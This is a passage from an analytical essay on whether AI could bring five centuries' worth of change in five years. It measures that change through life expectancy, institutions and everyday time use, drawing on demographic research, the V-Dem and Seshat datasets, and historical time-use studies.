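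The same formula shows why curing a single disease adds so little to lifespan. Keyfitz (1977) explained that the benefit depends on how long the people saved live before dying of something else. Eliminating a cause responsible for a quarter of deaths at every adult age would add 3.4 years. To add 43 years this way, medicine would have to eliminate the causes of about 97% of deaths.

### Amodei's forecast of 150

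Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, forecasts an even larger rise in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he lists a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 among the possible results. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos that such a doubling is "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

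A life expectancy of 150 would easily pass the test if we measure the change by difference (77 more years), but fail if we measure it by ratio (2.1 times today's figure).

The trend only weakly supports the forecast, because the last doubling came largely from saving children, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing childhood disease. He argues that any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of very different advances, and that human scientists would probably have found a way to continue this one. But the trend has already slowed in the countries where people live longest.

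S. Jay Olshansky, who has studied life expectancy for decades, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports their main results, which cover Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. At current death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys would live to 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% fewer deaths at every age, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% fewer. The eight-year rule implies a cut of about 8% for each extra year, so it may be too optimistic, especially for women. Reaching even 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

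*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no generation is forecast to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from slower gains in survival under age five. Those deaths are already on record, so better medicine for old people cannot undo that part of the slowdown.

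Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. Across 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019, they found that average gains in life expectancy had roughly halved, but the leading regions were still gaining steadily. In the 2010s, life expectancy in those regions rose by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women. They also cite a finding by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel that women's life expectancy in the record-holding country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. This disagreement hardly matters for the five-century claim, because even three months a year would add only six years by 2050, and the test requires 43.

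All these figures describe people whose ageing nobody has altered. Olshansky writes in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that large increases are unattainable "as long as aging remains unchanged". Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research into reversing ageing, objects that the 2024 paper shows only that breakthroughs are necessary and gives no reason to think them implausible. *Hacking Aging* adds that no law of nature makes human death risk rise exponentially with age, and that the risk could rise very slowly or stay constant for long periods.

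Gompertz's formula shows how much average lifespan depends on the rate of aging. With the American figures, it gives an average life of 79 years. If people aged half as fast from the start of life, so that *β* fell to 0.0425 and *α* stayed the same, the average would be 142. To add 43 years to the current average, the risk of death would have to double every 14 years instead of every eight. That looks like a modest change compared with cutting death rates by 97% at every age.

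No one knows whether it can be achieved in people. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* cites an experiment in which silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, but worms are very different from people. Amodei points to drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Even if a drug lengthened the average human life by 50%, life expectancy would be about 110, which would still fail the test. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) reports that some leading biologists of ageing at the time thought medicine could add only about 30%, which would raise life expectancy to 95.

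Olshansky and the biologist Steven Austad have had a bet since 2000 on whether the first person to reach 150 is already alive. They agree that living to 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of the century. The demographers have strong evidence against reaching 116 with the present kind of medicine, but that evidence is little help in predicting whether such a breakthrough will come.

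### How long testing takes

A breakthrough also has to get through clinical trials. AI has made some parts of drug development faster. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find and design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. It gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company asks regulators for approval.

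Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of Insilico Medicine, says the company has gone from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as nine to 18 months (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he adds. At the end of 2019, Insilico identified the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks. It hopes the drug will be approved in September 2030, nearly 11 years later.

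The Phase 3 trial and the approval process account for four of those years. The company expects to take 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites. Each patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Initial results should follow about a month after the last patient finishes, the application three months after that, and approval six months later. Better software and more hospitals could shorten the enrolment, which is the longest step, but not the year of treatment. Insilico Medicine reports that in an earlier trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres after 12 weeks in patients taking 60 mg a day. That was encouraging, but 12 weeks was too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

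Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He thinks delays of about a year per drug, with many drugs in testing at once, would still allow radical change in five to ten years.

Amodei is right about treatments with large, immediate effects. If half of a group of 10,000 men aged 70 took a drug that immediately halved their risk of death, about 58 of them would die in the first year at American death rates, compared with 115 of the others. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. If the drug instead halved the speed of ageing from the day they started taking it, about 584 of the treated men would have died after five years, compared with 649 of the others. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty,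 so even a trial of this size and length would leave doubt about a drug that could eventually add decades to people's lives. This is why he thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers see an effect without waiting for deaths. But they would still have to show that a change in the marker leads to longer lives.

### When the statistics would move

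Period life expectancy changes as soon as death rates do. In 2021, the world had up to 17.9% more deaths than expected, according to the WHO's *World health statistics 2026*. By the eight-year rule, an increase of that size at every age would lower period life expectancy by nearly two years. But babies born in 2021 did not lose two years of life, because the pandemic's death rates did not last. The United Nations found that from 2022 life expectancy returned to its earlier level in nearly all countries.

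A medical breakthrough would have the same effect in reverse. If death rates at every age fell in 2045 to a fortieth of today's, period life expectancy would jump to about 116 that year, and the claim could pass its lifespan test by the 2050 deadline. But a person aged 60 in 2045 would not turn 116 until 2101, and a baby born in 2045 would not reach that age until 2161. If the treatment wore off or caused harm after 20 years, the figure for 2045 would turn out to be wrong. Amodei similarly says in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within five to ten years and not yet know it.

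Drugs that only slow ageing could not produce this jump. If everyone stopped ageing for five years, each person would end the period with the death risk of someone five years younger, and period life expectancy would rise by only about five years. Halving the rate of ageing would add two and a half years. To add 43 years to life expectancy within five years, treatments would have to reverse most ageing, so that a 75-year-old became as healthy as a 37-year-old and stayed that way until 80. The same difficulty applies to Amodei's ten-year version of the forecast.

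They would also have to reach nearly everyone, because the test uses the world average. If only half the world's people gained 43 years, the average would rise by about 21. INED's *All countries* gives Northern America's life expectancy as 80.1 years. Bringing every region up to that level would add six years to the world average.

A forecaster who uses this test should also set a rule for estimating death rates at the oldest ages. Life tables often end with an open group such as "85 and over", and a common shortcut estimates the remaining years of life in that group as one divided by its death rate. At a death rate of 14% a year, this gives about seven more years. At a fortieth of that rate, it gives 286, because the shortcut in effect assumes that the risk of death never rises with age. Almost everyone in the group would still be under 100, so there would be little data on death rates at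 120 or 130. One reasonable rule is to assume that the risk keeps doubling every eight years beyond the last age with reliable data, unless the data show a slower rise.

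## Institutions: how differently people are governed and organised

In this section, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people deal with one another, such as marriage, a court or an army. Unlike output, energy and lifespan, institutions have no unit that would put 1500 and 2025 on the same scale. The five-century claim requires the forecaster to name one indicator for institutions, but the obvious candidates (democracy, slavery and literacy) all have serious faults. It may work better to list particular institutions and have several people judge how much each has changed.

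### Why institutions resist measurement

Institutions can be replaced by different kinds of institutions, whereas income only rises or falls. In many European towns of 1500, a guild decided who could practise a trade, trained them and looked after their widows. Licensing boards, colleges and pension funds now share that work, and this change can't be measured in doublings as income growth can.

Institutions can also change back. England abolished its monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660, so comparing 1640 with 1670 would miss both changes.

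The number of institutions also depends on how finely one divides them. A parliament with two chambers could count as one institution or two, and no fact determines which count is correct.

### Elected government

Muehlhauser measured political freedom by the share of the world's people who live in a democracy. His series gives 0.69% for 1800 and zero for every earlier year. The earlier figures are zero only because his source, the Polity IV dataset, starts in 1800, but he is confident that the true share before then was close to zero. Some people in 1500 voted for those who governed them, as in the Swiss mountain cantons, but they were a tiny part of the world's population.

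*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26% of people lived in democracies in 2025, including only 7% in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the government. Another 46% lived in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to qualify as democratic, and 28% lived in closed autocracies. Including electoral autocracies would raise the share of people under elected government to 72%.

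The democratic share is a poor test of the five-century claim because it was 50% in 2005, and the change since 1500 looks about twice as large if we stop measuring then. The share has a ceiling of 100% and has closed 26% of the gap to it since 1500. To match those five centuries of change, it would have to close 26% of the remaining 74 points, which would bring it to 45%, slightly below its 2005 level.

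The classification of a single country can also change the result substantially. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy. Moving it up one category would raise the share of people living in democracies from 26% to about 44%. Nord and colleagues consider 21 countries too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence.

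Scoring countries by degree avoids such jumps, but the result depends on whether the average is weighted by population. On an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1, the population-weighted average has fallen 30% from its peak in 2003, to its 1978 level, while the unweighted average across countries has fallen only 10% from its peak in 2012, to its 1995 level.

### Slavery and serfdom

Muehlhauser thinks the share of people who are not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, because slavery takes away so many freedoms at once. He tried to estimate it by collecting scholars' figures for particular regions and dates. Where he had none, he planned to use the rate from the most similar time and place, then ask historians which guesses they most disagreed with. The vast majority of cases had no figures, and he ran out of time. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, also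 found the available estimates very rough.

Muehlhauser guesses that the share of people enslaved rose until about AD 500, held steady or fell somewhat until 1500, rose sharply during the international slave trade, and then collapsed as abolition spread. Average income, by contrast, rose slowly until the nineteenth century and fast after that.

A comparison of 1500 with 2025 leaves out the worst of this history, the transatlantic slave trade, because it began after the first date and ended long before the second. According to Juniata College (2004), the first ship to carry enslaved people directly from Africa to the Americas seems to have sailed in 1519, and the last in 1867. By 2004, historians had documented 27,233 of these voyages, which they thought was about two thirds of the total.

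The answer also depends on whether we count serfs along with slaves. About 10% of people in England were slaves before the Norman Conquest of 1066, and the new lords turned many of them into serfs, partly to avoid having to supervise them. Serfs had more rights than slaves, but they could not leave the land. England soon became much freer if we count only slaves, but hardly changed if we include serfs.

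Laws are easier to date. Iceland was the first state to abolish slavery, in 1117, and Mauritania was the last, in 1981. Slavery persists illegally in several countries, but the great majority of people are now free. The share of people who are free is so close to its maximum that the five-century claim's rule excludes it as a measure.

### Literacy, towns and the reach of the state

Literacy is nearly as close to its ceiling. Almost nine in ten adults worldwide can read, whereas only a small minority could in 1500. If the share has risen from 10% to 87%, a rise to 98% would be enough to pass. Muehlhauser left education out of his comparison because he sees it mainly as a means to wealth, technology and freedom.

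The share of people living in towns has more room to rise. It is now above half, and in 1500 it was probably below a tenth, though both figures depend on the minimum size that counts as a town. A rise from 5% to 57% closes 55% of the gap to 100%. Closing 55% of the remaining gap would take the share to about 81%, so about two billion more people would have to live in towns within five years. This would be a demanding test, but it would measure where people live more than how they are organised.

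Anthropologists often measure the reach of the state by counting the levels of authority above the local community. According to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that now covers 1,264 societies, includes this measure. The count distinguishes a kingdom from a band of foragers well, but it captures almost none of the change in large states since 1500. A village in Ming China came under a county, a prefecture, a province and the emperor. A Chinese village today has only one more level above it, the township, although the modern state also runs schools, vaccinates children and issues identity cards.

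Tax as a share of national output would capture more of this. Rich countries' governments typically collect between a quarter and a half of output, while European rulers in 1500 probably collected well under a tenth. But most governments of the time left no records from which anyone could calculate a world average.

### What V-Dem and Seshat cover

Two large research projects have tried to record institutions systematically. One of them, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), publishes the *Democracy Report*. It uses ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts on over 600 attributes of government, such as media censorship and the independence of judges, in 202 countries and territories.

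V-Dem's data begin in 1789. *Introducing the Historical Varieties of Democracy Dataset* (Knutsen, Teorell and colleagues, 2019) describes the historical part, which has about 260 indicators for 91 states and colonies, in many cases up to 1920. The V-Dem Institute's *Historical V-Dem* notes that these include former states such as Bavaria. Knutsen told the University of Oslo that the data show different degrees of democracy in the past, which a yes-or-no measure would miss. But the data leave out the first 289 years after 1500, and they cover government, not marriage or money.

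Seshat, a databank that historians and social scientists founded in 2011, has the opposite gap. It concentrates on the period between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2020, *An Introduction to Seshat*). By 2019 it held nearly 300,000 records on more than 400 societies, from independent villages to empires. Its list of variables had passed 1,500, on subjects including warfare, religion, farming and public goods, but the team was actively working on only about 500. Researchers have used parts of the databank to place societies on a single scale of complexity.

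Seshat covers 1500 and V-Dem covers the present, but neither covers both. Combining them would not help much, because Seshat mostly records whether a feature existed, while V-Dem's experts mostly judge matters of degree.

Seshat's working methods are more useful here than its data. According to Seshat's *How we work*, research assistants first code each variable from published scholarship, then specialists check the codes, and a review board makes sure everyone has applied the same rules. The team prefers to break something into features that were either present or absent, rather than score it on an arbitrary scale. When experts disagree, the team keeps both answers. It also separates direct evidence from inference. For example, a coder can enter "inferred present" for iron smelting in a period that lacks direct evidence if people smelted iron in the periods before and after it.

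### Coding institutions one by one

A forecaster can adapt these methods to compare 1500 with 2025, and later 2025 with a world that AI has changed.

1. List the institutions, drawing on both dates. A list based only on the present would leave out serfdom, and one based only on 1500 would leave out the limited company.
2. Write a sentence or two on what each institution was like at each date for most of the world's people.
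3. Have several raters, ideally from different regions, code each institution without seeing one another's answers.
4. Publish the share that changed and how often the raters agreed.

Raters count an institution as *kept* if it does the same job under much the same rules. It is *altered* if it is still recognisably the same institution but its rules about who takes part, who decides or who enforces have changed. It is *replaced* if a different institution now does the job for most people, and *new* if nothing did the job before.

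They should also code what people actually deal with, even if the law still describes something else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* gives the example of taxis, whose share of trips in markets such as New York City fell from about 90% to 10% in five years. It concludes that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing platforms. Taxis still exist, often because of privileges such as special access to airports, so a rater who looked only at the law might code the system as "kept". But the commission still licenses the platforms' drivers, so "altered" would also be a reasonable code.

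The table applies the method to ten institutions. The three raters and their codes are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Institution | Around 1500 | 2025 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Agreement between families | Increasingly the couple's choice | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| Inheritance | Mostly to children | Mostly to children, often taxed | Kept | Kept | Altered |
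| Organised religion | Rulers usually back one faith | Most states tolerate several | Altered | Kept | Altered |
| Money | Coins, valued largely for their metal | Bank deposits and state-issued notes | Altered | Replaced | Replaced |
| Courts | Lords, clergy and royal judges | State judges applying national law | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| Choice of rulers | Birth or conquest | Elections, many of them unfair | Replaced | Replaced | Altered |
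| Nation state | Dynasties, empires and city states | About 200 states with citizens and borders | Replaced | New | Replaced |
| Forced labour | Slavery and serfdom, both legal | Wage labour; slavery illegal | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced |
| The firm | Family workshops and partnerships | Companies owned by shareholders | Altered | Replaced | New |
| Schooling | Tutors and religious schools for a few | Compulsory state schools | Altered | Altered | Replaced |

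Of the 30 codes, 27 (90%) are something other than "kept". Almost everything changes somewhat in five centuries, so that share is too close to 100% to be useful. The share coded as "replaced" or "new" is 43%, which leaves more room for comparison.

Each institution gives three pairs of raters, so there are 30 pairs in all, and 15 of them (50%) agree. Some of that agreement is luck. If the raters had handed out the four codes at random, each as often as it appears in the table, they would still have agreed 37% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

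κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.50 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.21

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.21 is poor. If we merge "kept" with "altered" and "replaced" with "new", the raters agree 73% of the time and kappa rises to 0.46. People seem more likely to agree on whether an institution was replaced than on exactly how it changed, though we would need real raters to confirm this.

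The share replaced or new fits the test in the five-century claim because it starts at zero in either period and cannot exceed 100%. If real raters also arrived at 43% for 1500 to 2025, institutions would pass once the same raters coded at least 43% of a comparable list as replaced or new over a five-year period. Using the same raters matters because someone quick to call things "replaced" will be equally quick both times.

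The share still depends on how finely the list is divided. If we split the nation state into citizenship, passports and fixed borders, and every rater codes all three as replaced or new, the share rises from 43% to 53%. The forecaster therefore has to fix the list for the future period in advance and divide it about as finely as the historical one. The forecaster should also set a rule for adding new institutions, for example that most of the world's adults deal with them at least once a year.

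### What AI would have to replace

For AI to pass this test, four or five institutions out of ten would have to be replaced worldwide. The firm would count as replaced if organisations without human staff produced most of the world's output, and courts would count as replaced if software decided most cases without a human judge. If judges only used AI to draft rulings, courts would count as altered.

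Change this fast has happened within single countries. Between 1917 and 1922, Russia's revolutionaries ended the monarchy, took over most large firms, abolished the old courts and ended the church's legal authority over marriage. No five-year period has brought similar change to the whole world.

In Overcoming Bias' *Big Institution Changes by 2075*, the economist Robin Hanson divided the last three centuries into six fifty-year periods and asked poll respondents how the period from 2025 to 2075 would compare with them for institutional and policy change in the West. They gave a 56% chance that it would rank above second place.

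Hanson also listed 32 changes that might happen by 2075. Judging by readers' comments on Overcoming Bias, they include nuclear deregulation, rule by AIs and "futarchy", his proposal to let betting markets choose policies. The median estimate from seven AI language models was that 12 of the 32 would happen, but people gave a 74% chance that seven or fewer would.

The 38% here (12 out of 32) and the 43% in the worked example are close but measure different things. Hanson chose items because they might change, whereas the table includes institutions such as inheritance that have barely changed. His forecasts also cover fifty years. Twelve changes spread evenly over that time come to about one every four years, so most of them would have to happen together in a five-year run.

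Hanson ranked the individual changes by their probability multiplied by their impact. This score doesn't show whether a change is likely, because a change with a 50% chance and an impact of 2 scores the same as one with a 5% chance and an impact of 20. Testing the five-century claim requires the probabilities alone.

### Brake or casualty

Many people expect law and politics to slow AI's effects, as the rules on drug trials slow new medicines. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026) quotes an example from animal advocacy. Some advocates expect AI to make meat grown from cells cheap, but they also expect farm lobbies to keep getting it banned, perhaps pushing harder as it becomes a stronger competitor.

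Dickens replies that there is no obvious reason why the politics of 2026 should still apply once AI can do everything people do. Forecasters sometimes assume institutions will stay the same because they can't tell how institutions will change, but he points out that this is also a prediction. He thinks AI progress will either slow down or transform society as well as technology.

He is right that nobody can assume by default that present laws will remain, but this does not show which ones would disappear. One reader answered that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and nobody travelling beyond the Moon. Another thought that many people would refuse cell-grown meat even if it were legal, in which case repealing the bans would achieve little.

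In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect markets and democracy to survive by adapting, "perhaps radically". They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that it was heading for collapse. Democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil, and wages rose far above their level in Marx's time. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that AI could replace markets with central planning. A planner with enough computing power could process all the information in an economy, but much of that information exists only once people choose between goods at real prices.

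Goldstein and Salib accept that new designs will be necessary. If AIs could vote, for example, someone could win an election by making copies of them. Under the coding scheme, a democracy that solved this problem would probably count as altered, so Goldstein and Salib are in effect predicting that institutions will fail the test even if AI transforms the economy.

The weakness in their historical argument is that governments and employers have always needed people. *Is Progress Inevitable?* sets out the view that free institutions spread because free, educated people are more productive than slaves and serfs. If so, that reason would disappear in an economy that runs on machines. *Liberty by Design* makes the related point that companies, governments and armies now fail if enough people refuse to work for them, but a leader with automated soldiers and officials would not face that risk.

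Recent history is not very reassuring either. Political power is more widely shared than in Marx's day, but the proportion of people living in democracies has roughly halved since 2005, even though machines could not yet replace officials or soldiers.

AI could also make institutions last longer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could take over every task an institution needs to survive. A government or church whose AI staff stuck to their original goals might then avoid the drift that comes with each new generation of people. Raters would code that institution as kept, even if AI had made it far more powerful.

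The argument that institutions will slow AI therefore weakens as AI stops depending on people to approve, staff and enforce things. If existing law holds, institutions will probably fail their test, and AI will have to pass the other four under that law, including its rules on drug trials and power stations. A forecaster who expects growth to need little extra energy therefore has to predict that institutions will change enough to pass.

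## Everyday life: how different an ordinary day has become

Everyday life, the last of the five dimensions, is as hard to measure as institutions. Counting hours works better than the usual methods of ranking the centuries or imagining a time traveller, because it gives a figure that someone else can check. An office worker now spends about half of their waking time on things that a farm labourer in 1500 never did, or did by wholly different means. To change as large a share of the day, AI would have to replace both paid work and television.

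### Ranking ten centuries

In *Human Race*, the historian Ian Mortimer asks which of the last ten centuries changed the Western world most. The idea came to him in December 1999, when a newsreader said it was the twentieth. Mortimer wasn't sure, because most Westerners in 1900 already "lived pretty much as I did". They went to school, wore suits, could read, had some medicine and voted for their governments.

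Mortimer judges a change by how much it affected people, not how clever it was. By this measure, the printing press did little on its own, since few people could read. Translations of the Bible into everyday languages did far more, partly because they encouraged large numbers of women to learn to read. McConnachie (2014), in *Why the most important years in history were from 1347 to 1352*, retells Mortimer's story of retired Somerset farmers who debated which invention had most changed their lives. They chose the Wellington boot over tractors, fertilisers and pesticides.

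Mortimer compares centuries using a scale of human needs, which a reviewer on The StoryGraph traces to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. A reader's blog post, *What is the Point of History?*, lists the eight needs: physiological needs (such as food), security, law and order, health, ideology, community support, personal enrichment and community enrichment. According to reader reviews on Goodreads, which lists the book under its American title, *Millennium*, he collected figures such as war deaths, life expectancy and wealth per head, calculated the percentage change over each century, and ranked the centuries for each need. The twentieth century came first and the nineteenth a close second.

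Reviewers liked the book more than the method. Several on Goodreads object that it covers only the West, and one complains that Mortimer introduces his measures at the end instead of applying them from the first chapter. McConnachie doubts that Mortimer believes his own result. Looking at a photograph of his great-grandfather, Mortimer reflects that the man had more in common with Mortimer than with his own great-grandfather in 1800, which suggests that the nineteenth century should have ranked first. In AIER's *The Times May Be A-Changing, But Which Times Changed the Most?* (2021), the reviewer found each chapter persuasive in turn and suspected that most historians would choose whichever century they had studied.

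The scoring has deeper problems. Percentage change favours whatever started low, as the earlier comparison of ways to count a gap showed. Ranking ignores the size of a lead, so a century that narrowly leads on one need gets the same credit as one that leads by a factor of ten. Centuries are also arbitrary units. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, DeLong considers 1870 to 2010 the most consequential years in history, a period that includes the end of the nineteenth century, Mortimer's runner-up, and all of the twentieth, his winner.

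Comparing the start of a century with its end can also hide changes in between. Mortimer thinks the five years from 1347 to 1352 were perhaps the most formative in Western history, because of the Black Death, which killed about 45% of people in England within seven months. Yet the fourteenth century does not come first in his comparison of how much each century changed. The Black Death shows that everyday life can change enormously in five years, though in this case the cause was mass death.

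Mortimer's remark about 1900 is more useful than his ranking, but it makes the period sound more modern than it was. In 1900 hardly any women could vote in national elections, few homes had electricity, and doctors had no antibiotics. The remark also applies only to the West. Most people in Asia and Africa still farmed by hand, so the case that the twentieth century changed the most is much stronger for the world as a whole.

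### Dying of surprise

In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) proposed a more vivid measure, the Die Progress Unit, which is the number of years a person would have to travel into the future to die from the shock of what they saw. He estimated it at more than 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and a couple of centuries since then.

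Urban explained the reasoning in a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported. Suppose we brought George Washington from 1750 to the present and showed him cars, the space station and a phone that shows his position on a map. Urban thinks seeing them would kill him. If Washington then went back to 1500 and brought Leonardo da Vinci to 1750, Urban doubts that da Vinci would die too. To kill someone with the sights of 1750, Washington would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer who had never seen a crowd, a tall church or an ocean-going ship.

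On this account, most of the change in everyday life since 1500 came after 1750. AIER quotes Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, making a similar point. He thinks someone in Napoleon's France lived much as her ancestors had three centuries earlier, but would have found life two generations later alien.

The timing is plausible, but shock is a poor way to measure change. Urban offers the unit partly as a joke, and all three of his figures rest on his own guesses about how people would react. Something close to his experiment happened in the 1930s, when Australian gold prospectors entered the highlands of New Guinea, where about a million people farmed with stone tools and knew nothing of industrial society. The prospectors' aeroplanes terrified many of them, but nobody is known to have died from the shock.

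The result also depends on the visitor, just as the price someone would demand to live in another era depends on the person asked. A railway station might delight a curious engineer from 1750 and horrify his neighbour, while a small child might get used to it within a day. The unit also cannot compare large changes, because if the present would kill both da Vinci and Washington, we can't tell which of them would find it stranger.

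Judging change by how shocking it is also gives too much weight to gadgets. Urban's examples include the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that hardly anyone uses. A kitchen tap is less astonishing, but it saves someone from carrying water every day. Mortimer noticed the same bias when he asked people about the greatest changes in history. Most named flight, the atomic bomb, the computer, the internet or the mobile phone, and few thought of the abolition of slavery.

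### Counting hours

A measure that other people can repeat starts from how people spend their time. Divide an average day into activities and leave out sleep. For each activity, ask whether people in the other era did it at all and, if so, whether they did it by wholly different means. Then

share changed = minutes spent on activities that are absent or wholly different in the other era / all waking minutes

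One can calculate this share as the fraction of the labourer's day that has disappeared or as the fraction of the office worker's day that has no counterpart in the past.

Researchers have no time diaries from 1500, so they use court records, in which witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when something happened. *How Long Was the Working Day in London in the 1750s?* (Voth, 1996) used such testimony to reconstruct working hours. *Rhythms of Work* (Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to rural England from 1500 to 1700, with a collection of 9,650 tasks. In one case from October 1662, a butcher's wife in Cheshire got up about four in the morning, fetched a candle so that she and her husband could cut up meat, and set off with him at sunrise for Chester market, seven and a half miles away. When studying working hours, Whittle and colleagues leave out tasks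 closely linked to the crime itself, since these would exaggerate how much people did at night.

In their data, people began work between five and eight in the morning and were busiest from eight to noon and from two to six, with dinner in between. Labourers did 74% of their tasks between six in the morning and six in the evening. They threshed grain and cut wood in autumn and winter, drove carts and dug earth in spring, and brought in the harvest in summer. Monday was as busy as other weekdays, and Sunday was only somewhat quieter, since animals still needed feeding.

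Whittle and colleagues find no clear trend within the two centuries. They count tasks, which may take minutes or hours, so the labourer's minutes in the table below are rough estimates. The estimates assume ten hours of paid work on 273 days a year, which leaves out Sundays and about 40 holy days. Labourers in 1500 had more holy days than their grandchildren, because reforms that began in 1536 removed dozens of feasts from the calendar.

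The modern figures are much better. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked about 6,100 people what they had done in the 24 hours from 4 a.m. the day before. The table uses the averages over all seven days of the week for employed adults without children at home, from the Bureau's *Time spent in primary activities for the civilian population*. The survey does not give separate figures for office workers, so the table assumes this person does all their paid work at a computer.

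| Minutes per day | Labourer, 1500 (estimate) | Office worker, 2025 | Wholly different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, including travel to it | 450 | 326 | Yes |
| Watching television | 0 | 133 | Yes |
| Phone calls, messages and email | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Cooking, cleaning and other chores | 90 | 97 | Arguable |
| Shopping | 20 | 41 | Arguable |
| Washing and dressing | 20 | 45 | Arguable |
| Reading, computer use, rest and other leisure | 90 | 89 | Arguable |
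| Eating and drinking | 90 | 70 | No |
| Company and sport | 110 | 50 | No |
| Caring for other people | 30 | 13 | No |
| Worship, learning and public duties | 30 | 24 | No |
| Anything else | 0 | 14 | No |
| Total awake | 930 | 911 | |

If we count only the clear cases, 48% of the labourer's day has gone and 51% of the office worker's day is new. Including the arguable rows raises these shares to 72% and 81%. Whether we include those rows matters more than any likely error in the labourer's hours. If he worked nine hours a day instead of ten and spent the extra hour in company, the 48% would fall only to 44%.

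One way to settle the arguable cases is to ask whether a competent adult from the other era could manage the activity after an hour's instruction. The labourer could learn to use a shower, a gas cooker or a washing machine, but he could not do the office worker's job, and few office workers could thresh grain all day. Under this rule, most of the arguable rows count as unchanged, which supports a figure near 50%. As with institutions, several people should apply the rule separately and publish how often they agree.

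The five-century claim requires a world average, but both days described here come from rich regions. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, many of them with hand tools, and about two billion people cook with wood, charcoal or dung. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of people have a day that is 15% new, half have one that is 40% new, and a quarter live like the office worker. The world average would then be 37%, which lowers the threshold for AI considerably.

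### Work, talk and grief

Many people think measures like this miss the point because, despite all the new machines, the things that matter most in a life have barely changed. People in 1500 also worked for a living, ate with their families, gossiped, worried about what the neighbours thought and mourned their dead. According to *What is the Point of History?*, Mortimer ends his book with the similar thought that, whatever happens, people will go on finding joy in imperfect lives.

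The evidence on time use gives this view some support. Hailwood (2020), in *Time and Work in Rural England, 1500-1700*, finds that rural work was already more regular than the historian E. P. Thompson's theory allows. Thompson argued that factories had imposed regular hours on people whose work had been casual and irregular. Whittle and colleagues describe the shape of the rural working day as "recognisably modern". Working hours alone would suggest little change over five centuries. Americans who work full time average 8.5 hours on the weekdays they work, not much less than the ten assumed for the labourer.

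Any two human lives look alike if we describe them broadly enough. Hunter-gatherers also worked, ate together, gossiped and grieved, so judging by these similarities would imply that neither farming nor industry changed anything important.

Even if the feelings are the same, people have them at different times and for different reasons. Where half of all children died before adulthood, most parents of several children buried at least one, while few parents in rich countries do today. Grief for a child is probably no less terrible than it was, but it has gone from an ordinary part of family life to a rare disaster, which seems like more than a change of setting. The time-use table also leaves this out, because it covers only how people spent their time.

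People also now see more technological change within a single lifetime. In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), Max Roser points out that the technologies our ancestors knew as children were still central to their lives in old age. Many people in the twentieth century, by contrast, lived to see both the first aeroplane flight and the first Moon landing, 66 years apart.

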